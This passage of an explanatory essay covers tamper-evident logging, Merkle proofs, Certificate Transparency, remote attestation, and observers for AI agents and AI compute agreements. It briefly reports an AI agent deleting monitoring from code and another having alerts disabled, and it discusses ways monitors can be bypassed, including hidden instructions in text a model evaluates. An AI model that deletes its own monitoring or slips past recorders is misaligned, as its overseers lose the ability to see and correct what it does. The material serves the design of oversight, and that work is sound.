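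Deleting entries from the end of the log is even easier. If the bank deletes entry 3, the first two entries still match their hashes, so the bank has nothing to recalculate. Anyone who holds h₃ can tell that the log was once longer, but h₂ alone is not enough. A missing report at the end of a numbered series is hard to notice for the same reason.

A hash chain therefore still needs an outside party, but that party only has to store one short hash instead of a copy of the whole log.

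### Proving one entry among a million

To check a chain from the start, the monitor needs every entry, and a bank won't disclose all its customers' transactions to prove that F paid. A *Merkle tree*, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single hash, the *root*, is left. For a log with four entries a, b, c and d:

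h_ab = H(H(a) ‖ H(b))

h_cd = H(H(c) ‖ H(d))

root = H(h_ab ‖ h_cd)

Suppose the monitor holds only the root, and c is F's payment. The bank sends c with H(d) and h_ab. The monitor hashes c, combines the result with H(d) to get h_cd, combines that with h_ab, and compares the outcome with the root. The two hashes sent with c are an *inclusion proof*. They reveal nothing readable about the other entries, and each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. Twenty 32-byte hashes, or 640 bytes, are enough for a log of a million entries, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

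A *consistency proof* shows that a newer version of the log only adds to an older one. Suppose the monitor kept the root h_ab from when the log had two entries, a and b. The log now has four entries, so the bank sends h_cd, and the monitor checks that H(h_ab ‖ h_cd) equals the new root. If the bank had changed or removed a or b, this check would fail. Logs of other sizes need a few more hashes, but the proof remains short. A monitor that checks a consistency proof with every new root knows that nobody has rewritten the entries covered by earlier roots.

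### Changing the key after every entry

A root protects only the entries written before it left the bank. An intruder who breaks in between two publications can rewrite everything since the last one. In 1997, the cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee described a property that narrows this gap, which they called *forward integrity*. The machine gives every entry a tag, calculated from the entry and a secret key, and then derives the next key and erases the old one:

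K₂ = H(K₁), K₃ = H(K₂), and so on

An intruder who takes over just before entry 1,000 finds K₁₀₀₀, and can use it to calculate all later keys and forge every entry from then on. The intruder can't run the hash function backwards to get K₉₉₉, so can't forge tags for earlier entries. An auditor who has kept K₁ can recalculate every key and check every tag, which would reveal changes to the earlier entries.

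*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) presents a method of this kind for logs on machines that an attacker may capture. The method takes little computation and also keeps the attacker from reading the earlier entries. When the machine and the auditor share a secret, however, the auditor can forge entries as well as check them. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) uses public-key cryptography to separate the two abilities, so F and S could both check the bank's log without being able to write in it.

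Intruders usually leave traces in the log before they gain full control of a machine, and then have to erase them. If the logging software queues entries and signs them later, an intruder can sometimes alter the queue first. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Nitro that removes this delay. It signs each entry inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, as soon as the event occurs, and immediately overwrites the key.

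Nitro also guards against deletion of the log's latest entries. It keeps a running tag that covers everything logged so far, so an intruder who deletes the last ten entries needs the tag from ten entries ago to hide the deletion. The intruder can't recalculate that tag because the keys for doing so no longer exist. An earlier system stored its old tags in readable form beside the log, where an intruder could copy the right one, but Nitro encrypts its stored tags. Zhao and colleagues tried two attacks from earlier research 20 times each, and the check detected the tampering and identified the intact entries every time.

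A slow logger can leave the record incomplete, because an overloaded machine drops entries. QuickLog2, the fastest earlier tamper-evident system, added between 16 and 895 per cent to the processor time of the tasks it recorded. Zhao and colleagues report that Nitro, a newer system, performs 10 to 25 times better than existing systems under heavy load and 2 to 10 times better in everyday work. In seven stress tests, QuickLog2 lost between 31 and 98 per cent of the log data, while Nitro lost at most 2.2 per cent. If data is lost after signing, the auditor's check would presumably fail as it does after a deletion, and the auditor couldn't tell an overloaded machine from an attack.

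A faster variant, Nitro-R, signs entries only after discarding repeats of the same event within one second. This removed 88 per cent of entries in the stress tests. A monitor that only checks whether something happened loses little, but one that limits how often an agent may do it would miss the repeats. Zhao and colleagues recommend plain Nitro for financial systems and government facilities.

Forward integrity depends on the keeper being honest until the break-in. If the bank has secretly kept a copy of K₁, it can rewrite the log at any time and give the new version valid tags. Others can detect the rewrite only by checking the log against something that had already left the bank, such as a root held by someone else.

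### DigiNotar and the public log

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority, a company that signs certificates stating that a particular public key belongs to a particular website. Browsers use these certificates to distinguish the real Google from an impostor. A certificate authority is therefore a trusted observer, and browsers around the world accepted DigiNotar's reports.

*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) gives the security firm Fox-IT's findings on the 2011 break-in at DigiNotar, a certificate authority. The intruder entered the company's network on 17 June, reached the segment with the certificate servers on 1 July, and issued the first rogue certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar detected the breach on 19 July and by the end of the month believed it was under control. On 28 August, a rogue certificate for Google's domains appeared in public. Attackers had been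 using it for weeks against roughly 300,000 people, nearly all of them in Iran, and had probably intercepted their traffic.

The investigators identified 531 rogue certificates but couldn't establish whether there were others. DigiNotar had generally kept its logs on the same servers that the intruder controlled, and the investigators found signs of tampering in them. Hoogstraaten and colleagues therefore concluded that the absence of suspicious entries could not show whether more certificates existed. Under the industry's standards, all the affected authorities' certificates had to be revoked.

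Forward integrity would probably not have helped much, because changing keys protect only the entries written before an intruder takes over the log. The intruder had access to the servers' part of the network nine days before issuing the first rogue certificate, so the most important entries may well have been written too late to be protected.

After the attack, engineers at Google developed Certificate Transparency, in which an authority submits each certificate to public logs run by other organisations. Each log is a Merkle tree, and its operator regularly signs the current root and the number of entries, which together form a *tree head*. Google can then search the logs for certificates in its name that it never requested. Programs that do this for website owners are also called monitors.

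A dishonest authority could leave its rogue certificates out of the log. As a remedy, Laurie, Langley and colleagues (2015) propose in *Certificate Transparency*, a draft of the technical standard, that browsers should eventually refuse certificates that appear in no log. In practice, browsers require a signed timestamp from a log operator. According to agwa.name's *How will Certificate Transparency Logs be Audited in Practice?* (2018), the timestamp is a promise to add the certificate to the log, within 24 hours for the logs that Chrome then accepted.

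This rule makes Certificate Transparency logs more complete than most, because an attacker can't use an unlogged certificate against people whose browsers enforce the rule. The parties to the purchase contract could similarly agree that a payment counts only once it appears in a public log. F would then have a reason to check for the entry. The method doesn't work for the ban on buying parts from Cmans, because Heathhedge can use the parts whether or not anybody has logged the purchase.

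### When each party sees a different log

An operator can still deceive people with a log that passes every check described so far. Suppose the operator keeps two versions of a log that are identical up to entry 5,000, after which only version A includes a rogue certificate for Google. The operator shows version A to browsers in one country and version B to Google's monitor. Each version has valid hashes, signed tree heads, inclusion proofs and consistency proofs. This is equivocation, and people who work on these logs call the result a *split view*.

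Two people can detect a split view by comparing tree heads, though neither could detect it alone. If the operator has signed different roots for the same number of entries, the two signatures prove the equivocation to anyone. If the tree heads cover different numbers of entries, the operator has to supply a consistency proof from one to the other, which it cannot feasibly do across a split. Exchanging tree heads for this purpose is called *gossip*.

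Gossip requires the two sides to be in contact, but an attacker who can intercept a victim's traffic may also be able to block that contact. A browser that reports which certificates it has seen also reveals which sites its user visits. *Log witnesses* reduce both problems. A log witness keeps the last tree head it approved and countersigns a new one only if given a consistency proof between the two. The countersignatures are sent with the tree head, so the browser can check them without contacting anyone else.

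Log witnesses may themselves be dishonest, so the browser has to require enough countersignatures that two conflicting tree heads cannot both get them. Suppose there are four log witnesses, at most one is dishonest, and the browser requires three countersignatures. Two conflicting tree heads would need six in total, but the dishonest witness can sign both and the three honest ones sign only one each, which makes five.

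In general, suppose there are n log witnesses, f of them dishonest, and the browser requires k countersignatures. A split view is impossible if 2k > n + f. The honest log witnesses must also be able to supply k countersignatures alone, in case the others refuse, so k ≤ n − f. Both conditions can hold only if n > 3f, so at least 3f + 1 log witnesses are needed, the same minimum as in the Byzantine generals problem.

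### How public logs have failed

Andrew Ayer is a software engineer who has run a Certificate Transparency monitor for nine years. In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, he counts 23 cases from 2016 to 2025 in which a log broke its own rules, 16 of which were fatal to the log.

In 11 of these cases, the log accepted certificates but added them later than promised or not at all. Another five were outages of several days. In four, the operator signed a tree head that was inconsistent with an earlier one, which a split view would also produce. The other three involved lost data, an inconsistent entry and a compromised signing key.

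Ayer attributes only one failure to a security breach. In Ayer's experience, checks meant to catch malicious operators have mostly caught innocent mistakes. In 2016, an operator used a real log's key for a test log, and in 2020 an operator connected a test log to live storage. Sometimes nobody was at fault. agwa.name's *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) describes how a single flipped bit, probably caused by a hardware error or a cosmic ray, made the Yeti 2022 log unusable. The operator couldn't repair an inconsistent tree head after signing it, because the log would then no longer match what had been signed.

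Users noticed nothing when the Yeti 2022 log failed, because a certificate normally carries timestamps from more than one log. This redundancy matters because even an accidental error can make a tamper-evident log fail its check. A failed check proves that the log doesn't match what its operator signed, but it doesn't prove tampering, since a cosmic ray can cause the same mismatch.

The list can include only failures that somebody noticed. It would miss a case where an operator showed a false version of the log to a few victims whose tree heads never reached anyone else. The list is therefore good evidence that the checks work on logs that people compare, but much weaker evidence that no operator has ever shown different people different versions.

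Many of the broken promises occurred because logs accepted certificates faster than they could add them, so Ayer advises operators to issue a timestamp only after they have signed and stored the new tree head. The same advice applies to any observer, because one that confirms a report before saving it can also break its promise. Ayer estimates that this advice, together with simpler storage and software that tolerates configuration mistakes, would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures.

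### Logs for AI agents

Researchers have recently applied these tools to AI agents that work for hours and make thousands of tool calls. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) considers disputes between organisations, such as when one firm's agent delegates a task to another firm's agent and the result causes damage. Neither firm will accept the other's log as neutral.

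Their recorder intercepts each tool call and logs what the agent proposed, what information it used, who delegated the task, which safety checks ran, whether a person approved, what was run and what came back. It chains the entries, groups them into batches and builds a Merkle tree for each batch. It then hashes each batch's root together with the previous result and publishes the new hash on a public blockchain. The operator keeps the entries and can disclose one without revealing the rest.

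The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions:

| Tampering | Hash chain only | With Merkle batches | With publication on a blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 9 of 10 detected | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Delete an entry | 9 of 10 detected | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Swap entries | 10 of 10 detected | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Equivocate | 0 of 10 detected | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

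The chain failed only at the last entry. But the first two columns are probably too favourable. An intruder who controls the machine could recalculate all the later hashes, as the bank did above, and the chain alone would then reveal nothing at any position. They could also rebuild any batch whose hash hadn't been published yet, so most of the protection comes from publishing the hashes.

The overhead is small. Recording an entry took a median of about 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for ordinary logging, and each entry took up 512 bytes instead of 272. Preparing the blockchain transaction at the end of a batch took around 30 milliseconds. At the fees the researchers assumed, publishing after every 100 entries would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a cheap secondary network, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. If the agent produces one entry per second, this schedule limits an intruder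 to rewriting roughly the last 100 seconds of entries. Publishing after every ten entries shortens this to ten seconds and raises the cost on the secondary network to about $23.

A blockchain also doesn't entirely prevent equivocation. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it to the operator to announce its recorder's blockchain address, for example in a signed statement. An operator could run two recorders and give two parties different addresses, so that each party sees a different log. The parties should therefore write the address into their contract.

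In *Verifiability-First Agents*, Gupta (2025) puts a wrapper around the agent's tools. The wrapper hashes each tool's inputs and outputs, adds a timestamp, and passes the record to a separate local service, which signs it with its own key. Small audit programs read the signed records and raise an alarm if the agent seems to be departing from its instructions. Gupta calls these records receipts, though they come from the agent's side and not from the party that received the request.

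The signatures show that each record is genuine, but Gupta's definition of a record doesn't include the hash of the previous one. Someone might therefore delete a whole record without leaving a trace, unless the storage has its own protection. Gupta also uses one signing key throughout and doesn't mention changing it, so an intruder who obtained the key could forge old records as well as new ones.

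Gupta tested the whole system in 150 episodes and found an average overhead of less than 6.5 per cent. The other results are hard to rely on because the text and the results table disagree. The text gives a 12.4 per cent improvement in detection time over simpler log monitoring, but the table shows a fall from 21.8 to 11.9 seconds, about 45 per cent. The false alarm rate is under 7 per cent in the text and 9 per cent in the table.

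### An observer that lies as it writes

Suppose F pays on day 5, and the bank, bribed by S, immediately records that no payment arrived. The entry fits the hash chain and has a valid place in the Merkle tree. The day's key produces a correct tag, and log witnesses countersign the tree head because they check only that the log has grown properly. The record passes every integrity check even though it is false, just as a false statement can carry a valid signature.

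All the designs have this weakness, but they differ in who would have to lie and who might notice:

| Design | Who writes the entry | Who holds the signing key | What could expose a false entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitro | Code in the machine's kernel | The machine, which keeps changing it, and the auditor | A record of the same event on another machine |
| Certificate Transparency | A log operator, from what a certificate authority submits | The log operator | The website's owner, who knows which certificates it requested |
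| Agent Flight Recorder | A recorder that intercepts tool calls | The operator, for the published hashes | The log of the outside system that the agent called |
| Verifiability-First Agents | A wrapper around the agent's tools | A local signing service | The outside system's log, or an audit program that notices a contradiction |

In every row, only somebody who knows the truth from another source can expose the lie. Greg (2014) made this point early about Certificate Transparency in *The Trouble with Certificate Transparency*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, objecting that a genuine certificate and a false one can sit side by side in the tree without gossip detecting anything. That is correct, and the system depends on website owners reading the logs. Log operators check submissions to some extent, but those checks can fail too. Hurst (2016), in *November 2015 Google ‘pilot’ and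 ‘aviator’ logged 3 certs with invalid signatures*, reports that a bug led two of Google's logs to accept three certificates they should have rejected, though the entries themselves were intact and properly logged.

In the two agent designs, information can also be false before it reaches the recorder. If F's agent calls a payment tool and the tool falsely replies "paid", an uncompromised recorder will log that reply accurately. Gupta's signed records prove only what the wrapper passed to the signing service, although Gupta describes them as proof of what was executed. A compromised wrapper could get a valid signature for an invented action.

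Tamper evidence does make lying harder in one respect. The bank has to choose its lie on day 5, before it knows whether anyone will dispute the payment or what other evidence will turn up, and it can't adjust the log later to fit F's documents. If F produces a confirmation signed by the bank on day 5, the log and the confirmation together will prove that the bank gave two different accounts.

None of this helps if the bank writes nothing. Bindschaedler and colleagues say they don't aim for a complete log, since the log alone can't reveal an action that bypassed the recorder or an entry that someone suppressed before the recorder chained it. Gupta's signing service is supposed to reject any action that doesn't go through the wrapper, but if an agent reaches a tool by another route, the service never receives the action. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway for tool calls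 on hardware that can prove which program is in control, which would make a bypass harder but not impossible.

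## Can hardware vouch for an observer?

Any observer that runs as software can be replaced by a modified copy. F might promise to run an approved reporting program on its own server, then run a copy that reports payments F never made. If the monitor asks the program to identify itself, the copy can give the same answer as the original. Bindschaedler and colleagues had this weakness in mind when they suggested hardware that can prove which program is in control.

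In *remote attestation*, a machine's processor, or a security chip beside it, records which software the machine loads. It then signs the record with a key that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to access.

### How remote attestation works

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the standard vocabulary for attestation. An *attester* produces evidence about itself, a *verifier* evaluates it, and a *relying party* decides what to do with the result. F's server would be the attester, and the monitor could be both verifier and relying party. The paper also distinguishes trust, which is a choice, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the system. Attestation gives F and S some evidence of an observer's trustworthiness.

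Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain one such system in detail. SEV-SNP protects a virtual machine, a self-contained computer in software that shares a physical server with others. It encrypts the virtual machine's memory so that the server's operator can't read it, and detects any attempt by the operator's software to change it. Attestation then works roughly as follows:

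1. A small separate processor on the chip hashes each block of memory as the server loads the virtual machine. The hashes form a chain: d_new = H(d_old ‖ H(contents) ‖ address ‖ type ‖ permissions). The last hash is the *measurement*. Changing one byte, or loading the same blocks in a different order, produces a different measurement.
2. The monitor sends a fresh random number, and the reporting program passes it to the small processor.
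3. The processor puts the measurement, the random number and its firmware version into a report of about one kilobyte. It signs the report with a key that is unique to that chip and firmware version, derived from secrets that AMD builds into the chip.
4. The monitor checks the key. AMD's root key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies the chip's key. The monitor should keep its own copy of the root key, and check that AMD hasn't revoked the chip's certificate.
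5. The monitor checks that the random number is the one it sent and that the measurement matches the approved value. It also rejects old firmware with known weaknesses, and any virtual machine that started with debugging switched on.

Without the random number, F could replay an attestation from last month, when the server was still running the approved program. F could also attest with the approved program and then send reports from another one. To prevent this, the program can create its own signing key and hash the public half together with the random number, so that the hardware signs both. Later reports signed with that key then come from the program the hardware measured, as long as nobody has stolen the key.

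F and S could both read the program's source code, build the program themselves, and write the resulting measurement into the contract as the approved value. This works only if every build is identical to the last byte, since even a differing timestamp inside a file would change the measurement. SEV-SNP can also take a signed copy of the expected measurement in advance and refuse to start any program that doesn't match it.

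Intel's TDX also protects whole virtual machines. A *trusted platform module* is an older, simpler chip that stores measurements and signs them. As Birkholz and colleagues point out, it depends on other components to supply those measurements. A computer often measures itself in stages. Permanent code measures the program that loads the operating system, and that program measures the operating system before starting it. Some accelerators, the chips that do most AI computation, can attest too.

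### What a valid attestation leaves open

A valid attestation shows that genuine hardware started a particular program, provided that the signing key is still secret. Asad and colleagues stress that the measurement identifies the program and gives no assurance about how it behaves. Several things can still go wrong:

- *The approved code may be faulty.* If the reporting program counts a cancelled payment as a completed one, attestation will confirm that F is running exactly that program. A program with a hidden back door has a perfectly good measurement as well.
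- *The inputs may be false.* The protected area covers the processor and the virtual machine's memory, but data from disks, networks and devices passes through equipment that the host controls, so F can still deceive an honest program.
- *The program may change later.* The measurement covers what the server loaded at the start. It leaves out files that the program opens afterwards, code that it downloads, and anything an intruder does once it is running.
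- *The manufacturer may fail.* Users have to trust AMD's production, firmware and handling of keys. Asad and colleagues describe this as swapping trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one. They also cite a 2026 finding by Shen and Qin, who used software alone to extract the secret behind the signing keys from the first generation of SEV-SNP chips. Anyone holding that secret can forge attestations for the chip.

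The first problem is worse when the observer is an AI agent. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung note in *AI Identity* (2026) that the same model can respond differently to the same input, so proof of which agent is running can't guarantee what it will do. F and S can read a short program that forwards bank notices and predict its behaviour fairly well. They can't do that with a language model, even if the measurement covers all its parameters.

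Now suppose the approved program runs on F's own server, under SEV-SNP, and F controls everything around the program but doesn't tamper with the chips. For the ban on buying from Cmans, suppose Heathhedge hosts a similar program.

| What the watched party tries | Does the hardware prevent or reveal it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| F swaps in a program that always reports payment | Yes, the measurement changes | |
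| F's system software alters the program's memory | Yes, the hardware detects the change | |
| F gives the program a forged bank statement | No | The bank signs its statements, and the program checks the signature |
| F switches the program off or blocks its reports | No | Numbered reports and regular summaries |
| F runs two copies and gives them different data | No, both copies attest correctly | The contract names the signing key of one copy |
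| Heathhedge orders parts from another computer | No | An observer outside Heathhedge's control |

A protected observer on F's server adds little for payments if the bank already signs statements for the program to check, because the bank could send those statements straight to the monitor. The observer is more useful for events that nobody outside the machine can see, such as an AI agent's tool calls.

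A measurement reveals changes only to what it covers, as OpenAI's two October cases illustrate. The Astra agent deleted the monitoring from a program's code. This would have changed the program's measurement, so a verifier that expected the approved value would have rejected it. The other agent had the alerts turned off. If alerts are a setting that the software reads after it starts, the measurement would have stayed the same.

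### Attackers with physical access

SEV-SNP is designed so that users don't have to trust the software that the server's operator runs, but it assumes that whoever houses the server won't physically tamper with the chips. In a commercial cloud, the operator and the host are usually the same company, so, as Asad and colleagues point out, users still have to trust the host even though the design treats that same company as untrusted when it acts as operator.

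In autumn 2025, academic researchers published WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, which showed how much depends on this assumption. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the first two concerned the company's third-generation Xeon server processors, and TEE.fail extended WireTap to the fourth and fifth generations and to Xeon 6. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that TEE.fail also affects SEV-SNP, and breaks attestation for Nvidia's accelerators because that attestation relies on protected virtual machines.

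On Intel's platforms, a valid signature was no longer proof of a genuine machine running the software it described, because someone with physical access could obtain an attestation key and sign false statements with it. One forged attestation passed Intel's checks at the highest trust level despite containing nonsensical measurements, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at Ritual, which is building a network on such hardware. Comparing the measurement with an approved value would have exposed that forgery, but a forger can just as easily copy the approved value.

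AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) describes a loss of confidentiality in the company's own chips. That can be nearly as bad for an observer, because an attacker who reads the observer's signing key from memory can forge reports in its name.

Both companies replied that their products were never meant to withstand such attackers. Intel says that this type of memory encryption offers no integrity protection against people with physical access, and that it had said so in 2021. It says it won't list the findings in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, but that an integrity mode on some newer processors can help against attacks like Battering RAM. AMD doesn't plan to fix TEE.fail, and it gave a similar answer to another report in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*.

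These replies are consistent with what the companies had published, but a customer can't tell from attestation alone who has physical access to the machine. Intel advises relying parties to understand the physical protection of the platforms they trust.

After the researchers set up a bot that produced fake attestations with a genuine key, Intel updated its lists of revoked certificates to limit the damage. A verifier that relies on old copies of these lists will still accept the fakes. In December 2025, AMD released firmware to address a different flaw that takes physical access to exploit, although AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes this flaw, too, as outside the threat model. Asad and colleagues add that current AMD firmware checks for one kind of memory tampering when the server starts and includes the result in the attestation.

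Another change is a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner, which Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026) define in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, a July 2026 draft by Intel engineers. A monitor could then require an observer to run on a machine owned by a cloud company the monitor trusts. The post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes the gap this fills. An attestation from Google's cloud carried no Google signature to show that the machine was in one of Google's data centres, so anyone could run the same published firmware at home and get an attestation that looked the same. The post says that the tools for ownership statements had not yet come out, but Intel has since released open-source programs that create and check them.

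An ownership statement is only as reliable as its signer, who need not be the owner. The draft provides no way to revoke a single statement, and Intel's tool makes each one valid for five years unless the issuer chooses a different period. The statement identifies the owner but doesn't show how well the owner guards the building. If a program ran on F's own server, the statement would correctly identify F as the owner, even though F has the strongest reason to tamper.

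F and S would therefore do better to put the observer in a third party's data centre, or in several. Several operators running the same observer would expose a false result as long as one was honest, but each additional data centre is another place from which F's financial data could leak.

### When the host owns the equipment

Sometimes no third party is acceptable as an observer. In nuclear disarmament, an inspector may want to confirm that a sealed container holds plutonium from a warhead. A detailed radiation measurement could settle this, but it could also reveal how the warhead works, so the host can't let the inspector see the measurement. The measuring device has to act as the observer inside the host's facility, and each side suspects the other of tampering with it.

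Specialists distinguish *authentication*, which gives the inspector confidence that the device's readings are genuine, from *certification*, which gives the host confidence that the device leaks nothing secret and is safe to use in the facility. The two conflict after the measurement, when the inspector wants to take the device apart to look for tampering but the host fears that it still contains secret data.

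The UK, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, began working on this problem together in 2007. They developed an *information barrier*, a device that measures the gamma radiation from a container and checks it against a criterion both sides have agreed on, such as whether the plutonium has a composition typical of weapons. The device shows the inspector only a red or a green light. In a field exercise in Norway, they used radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium, and Norway played the nuclear-armed state while the UK supplied the inspectors.

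Designing the device jointly helps with both requirements, because each side knows what every part is for and can object to parts it doesn't understand. The electronics are deliberately simple, which makes an extra circuit harder to hide. Tamper-evident seals on the containers and equipment let inspectors check that nobody has opened or swapped anything between visits.

Random selection deals with the conflict over taking the device apart. Suppose the host supplies ten identical devices. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes some of the others home to dismantle. The host keeps the device that measured the warhead, and the inspector dismantles only devices that have never been near one.

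To cheat, the host needs the inspector to use a rigged device and dismantle only clean ones. If two of the ten are rigged and the inspector dismantles three, the chance of this is 2/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7, or about 13 per cent. The table gives the host's chance of success in other cases.

| Rigged devices out of ten | Inspector dismantles one | Inspector dismantles three | Inspector dismantles all nine others |
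|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 18% | 13% | 0% |
| 5 | 28% | 6% | 0% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In a batch of ten, dismantling more devices can't push the risk below 10 per cent, because the host might rig only one and that one might be put into use. Repeating the whole procedure lowers the risk further: a host that rigs one device in each of three separate batches has only a one in a thousand chance of getting a rigged device into use every time. These figures hold only if the inspector recognises a rigged device when taking it apart.

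Attestation requires both sides to trust a manufacturer, whereas this method lets each side check the equipment itself. But the method covers only the containers the host presents, so a green light doesn't rule out warheads in a building the inspector doesn't know about.

### Agreements on AI computing

An agreement between states to limit AI development would raise much the same problem. One state owns a data centre full of accelerators, and another wants to know whether they are training a forbidden model. The owner won't disclose its models or data, and has reason to fear that any inspection device is there to spy.

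*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes *hardware-backed workload certificates*. When loading a job, the owner declares whether it trains or runs a model, and where in memory the model's parameters, training data and usage data will be. The machine's system software then checks that the model, data and code have the properties the agreement requires, for example by verifying the results of safety evaluations. The other state could receive the certificate without seeing the model, much as the inspector sees a light but not the spectrum.

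The scheme depends on chips that start up in a tamper-evident way, and it can optionally use protected execution like that provided by SEV-SNP and TDX. According to the proposal itself, hardware vendors' earlier attempts at some of this had exploitable vulnerabilities. The findings of 2025 are a more direct problem, because a state that owns the data centre has physical access to every chip for years, a situation that Intel and AMD exclude from their guarantees. With today's chips, such certificates would be weak assurance against a determined government unless seals, cameras or inspectors also protected the hardware.

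Random selection might carry over well, because a data centre contains so many similar chips. If an owner had rigged 1 per cent of a very large number of chips, an inspector who examined 300 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one rigged chip (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Recognising a rigged chip would be harder. The UK and Norway could keep their electronics simple, but an accelerator has billions of transistors, and the two states in an agreement are unlikely to have designed it together.

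An owner could also hide certificates, or run the forbidden job on computers it never declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats this as a separate goal and offers several checks that states could combine. Overall, it suggests six largely independent layers of verification. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. An employee may know about a secret data centre that no chip could reveal. It concludes that states could eventually verify such rules, but that many of the technologies involved have not yet been built or stress-tested.

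## Can the parties check their observers?

A rule that obliges PayPal to report payments correctly, as Modgil and colleagues suggested, works only if someone checks whether PayPal follows it. If an auditor checks PayPal, the parties may want a second auditor to check the first, and so on, but nobody checks the last auditor in the chain.

Extra auditors also add little protection if one bribe can corrupt them all, and an extra layer of monitoring can add a weakness. Brömme warns that attackers can target the monitoring through the content it reads, for example by hiding instructions in text that a language model evaluates.

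Designers have three main ways to check observers without an endless chain of further observers. Observers can check one another in a circle, the other party to each transaction can sign for what it received, or the parties can test the observer with questions whose answers they already know.

### Nodes that check one another

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system for networks whose computers, or nodes, belong to different organisations. Each node keeps a hash-chained log of every message it sends or receives, and a set of other nodes, called its reviewers, inspects that log.

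Suppose F sends the bank a payment as a message, and the bank's program should respond by reporting the payment to the monitor. PeerReview then works as follows:

1. F logs the message and sends it with a signed statement of its log's latest hash. The bank logs the message too, and acknowledges it with a signed hash of its own. The bank can no longer deny receiving the payment, because its signed hash covers that entry.
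2. F passes the bank's signed hash to the bank's reviewers. They ask the bank for the matching part of its log and check that all the hashes it has signed fit a single chain. If the bank keeps one log for F and another for S, this check exposes it.
3. The reviewers start their own copy of the bank's program from a saved state, feed it the recorded inputs, and compare its outputs with those in the log. If the copy reports F's payment and the bank's log contains no such report, the bank has broken the protocol.

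The reviewers need to know which program the bank is supposed to run, but they don't need a written specification of correct behaviour, because the program serves as one.

If a node's misbehaviour affects an honest node, every honest node will eventually either have proof against a faulty node involved or suspect one indefinitely. The node they identify may be an accomplice rather than the original culprit, because a faulty node can hide what another did to it. A node that ignores a message from an honest node also comes under suspicion until it answers. An honest node can never be proved faulty or stay under suspicion forever.

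To guarantee detection, PeerReview needs at least one honest node in each group made up of a node and its reviewers, which is a much weaker requirement than the honest majority needed for a vote. A reviewer that finds a fault can show others the signed log, and they can replay it themselves, so dishonest reviewers can't override the evidence by outnumbering honest ones. But voting can prevent a false report from affecting the verdict, whereas PeerReview only detects the fault afterwards. Haeberlen and colleagues accept that detecting it afterwards isn't enough where one fault does irreparable harm, as when a cash machine pays out money.

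Haeberlen and colleagues measured the cost on a file server and an email system:

| Measure | Without PeerReview | With PeerReview |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for an empty request to the file server | 78 microseconds | 1,624 microseconds |
| File server's capacity, two reviewers per server | Full | About one-third |
| Average traffic per node in the email system, five reviewers per node | 18.0 kilobits per second | 80.5 kilobits per second |

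Most of the delay comes from creating and checking signatures. The delay matters on a fast local network but hardly at all over the internet. Capacity falls to a third because each server must also replay the work of two others. Servers that postponed the replays until a quiet period handled short bursts at almost full speed.

Guaranteeing detection takes a lot of bandwidth in large networks. If 10 per cent of nodes may be faulty, the number of reviewers per node has to grow with the network, and Haeberlen and colleagues estimate that the email system could reach only about 130 nodes on the broadband connections of the time. Accepting a tiny risk of missing a fault allows a much larger network. With ten randomly chosen reviewers per node, the chance that all of a node's reviewers are faulty is 0.1¹⁰, so the chance of this happening to any of 10,000 nodes is about one in a million. With a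 similar relaxation in how nodes exchange signed hashes, the estimate rises to more than 10,000 nodes. The reviewers must be chosen at random, because a faulty node that picked its own could choose other faulty nodes.

Replay checks what a node did with its inputs, but it can't always check the inputs. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. Its program processes the false reading correctly, so the replay matches. Similarly, the bank can't hide a payment that F sent as a message, but a dishonest clerk can leave out one that F made in cash at the counter.

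Reviewers also see whatever the replay needs. Haeberlen and colleagues advise against checking the parts of a program that handle private data. For a bank, that might exclude most of what F and S want checked.

### What replay means for a language model

PeerReview requires a program to give the same outputs whenever it starts from the same state and gets the same inputs. Engineers can usually arrange this for ordinary software by recording the time of each event and the seed of any random number generator. A language model's outputs are harder to reproduce exactly.

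A model produces text in small units called tokens and usually chooses each one partly at random. Its output can vary even if it always takes the most probable token, because computers round the results of arithmetic. Adding the same numbers in a different order can therefore give slightly different totals, and the order may depend on how many other requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large model that always chose the most probable token gave 80 different outputs in 1,000 runs of the same prompt.

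A different answer on replay therefore doesn't prove that anyone cheated, and PeerReview no longer protects honest nodes. Several substitutes exist, and each tests something different.

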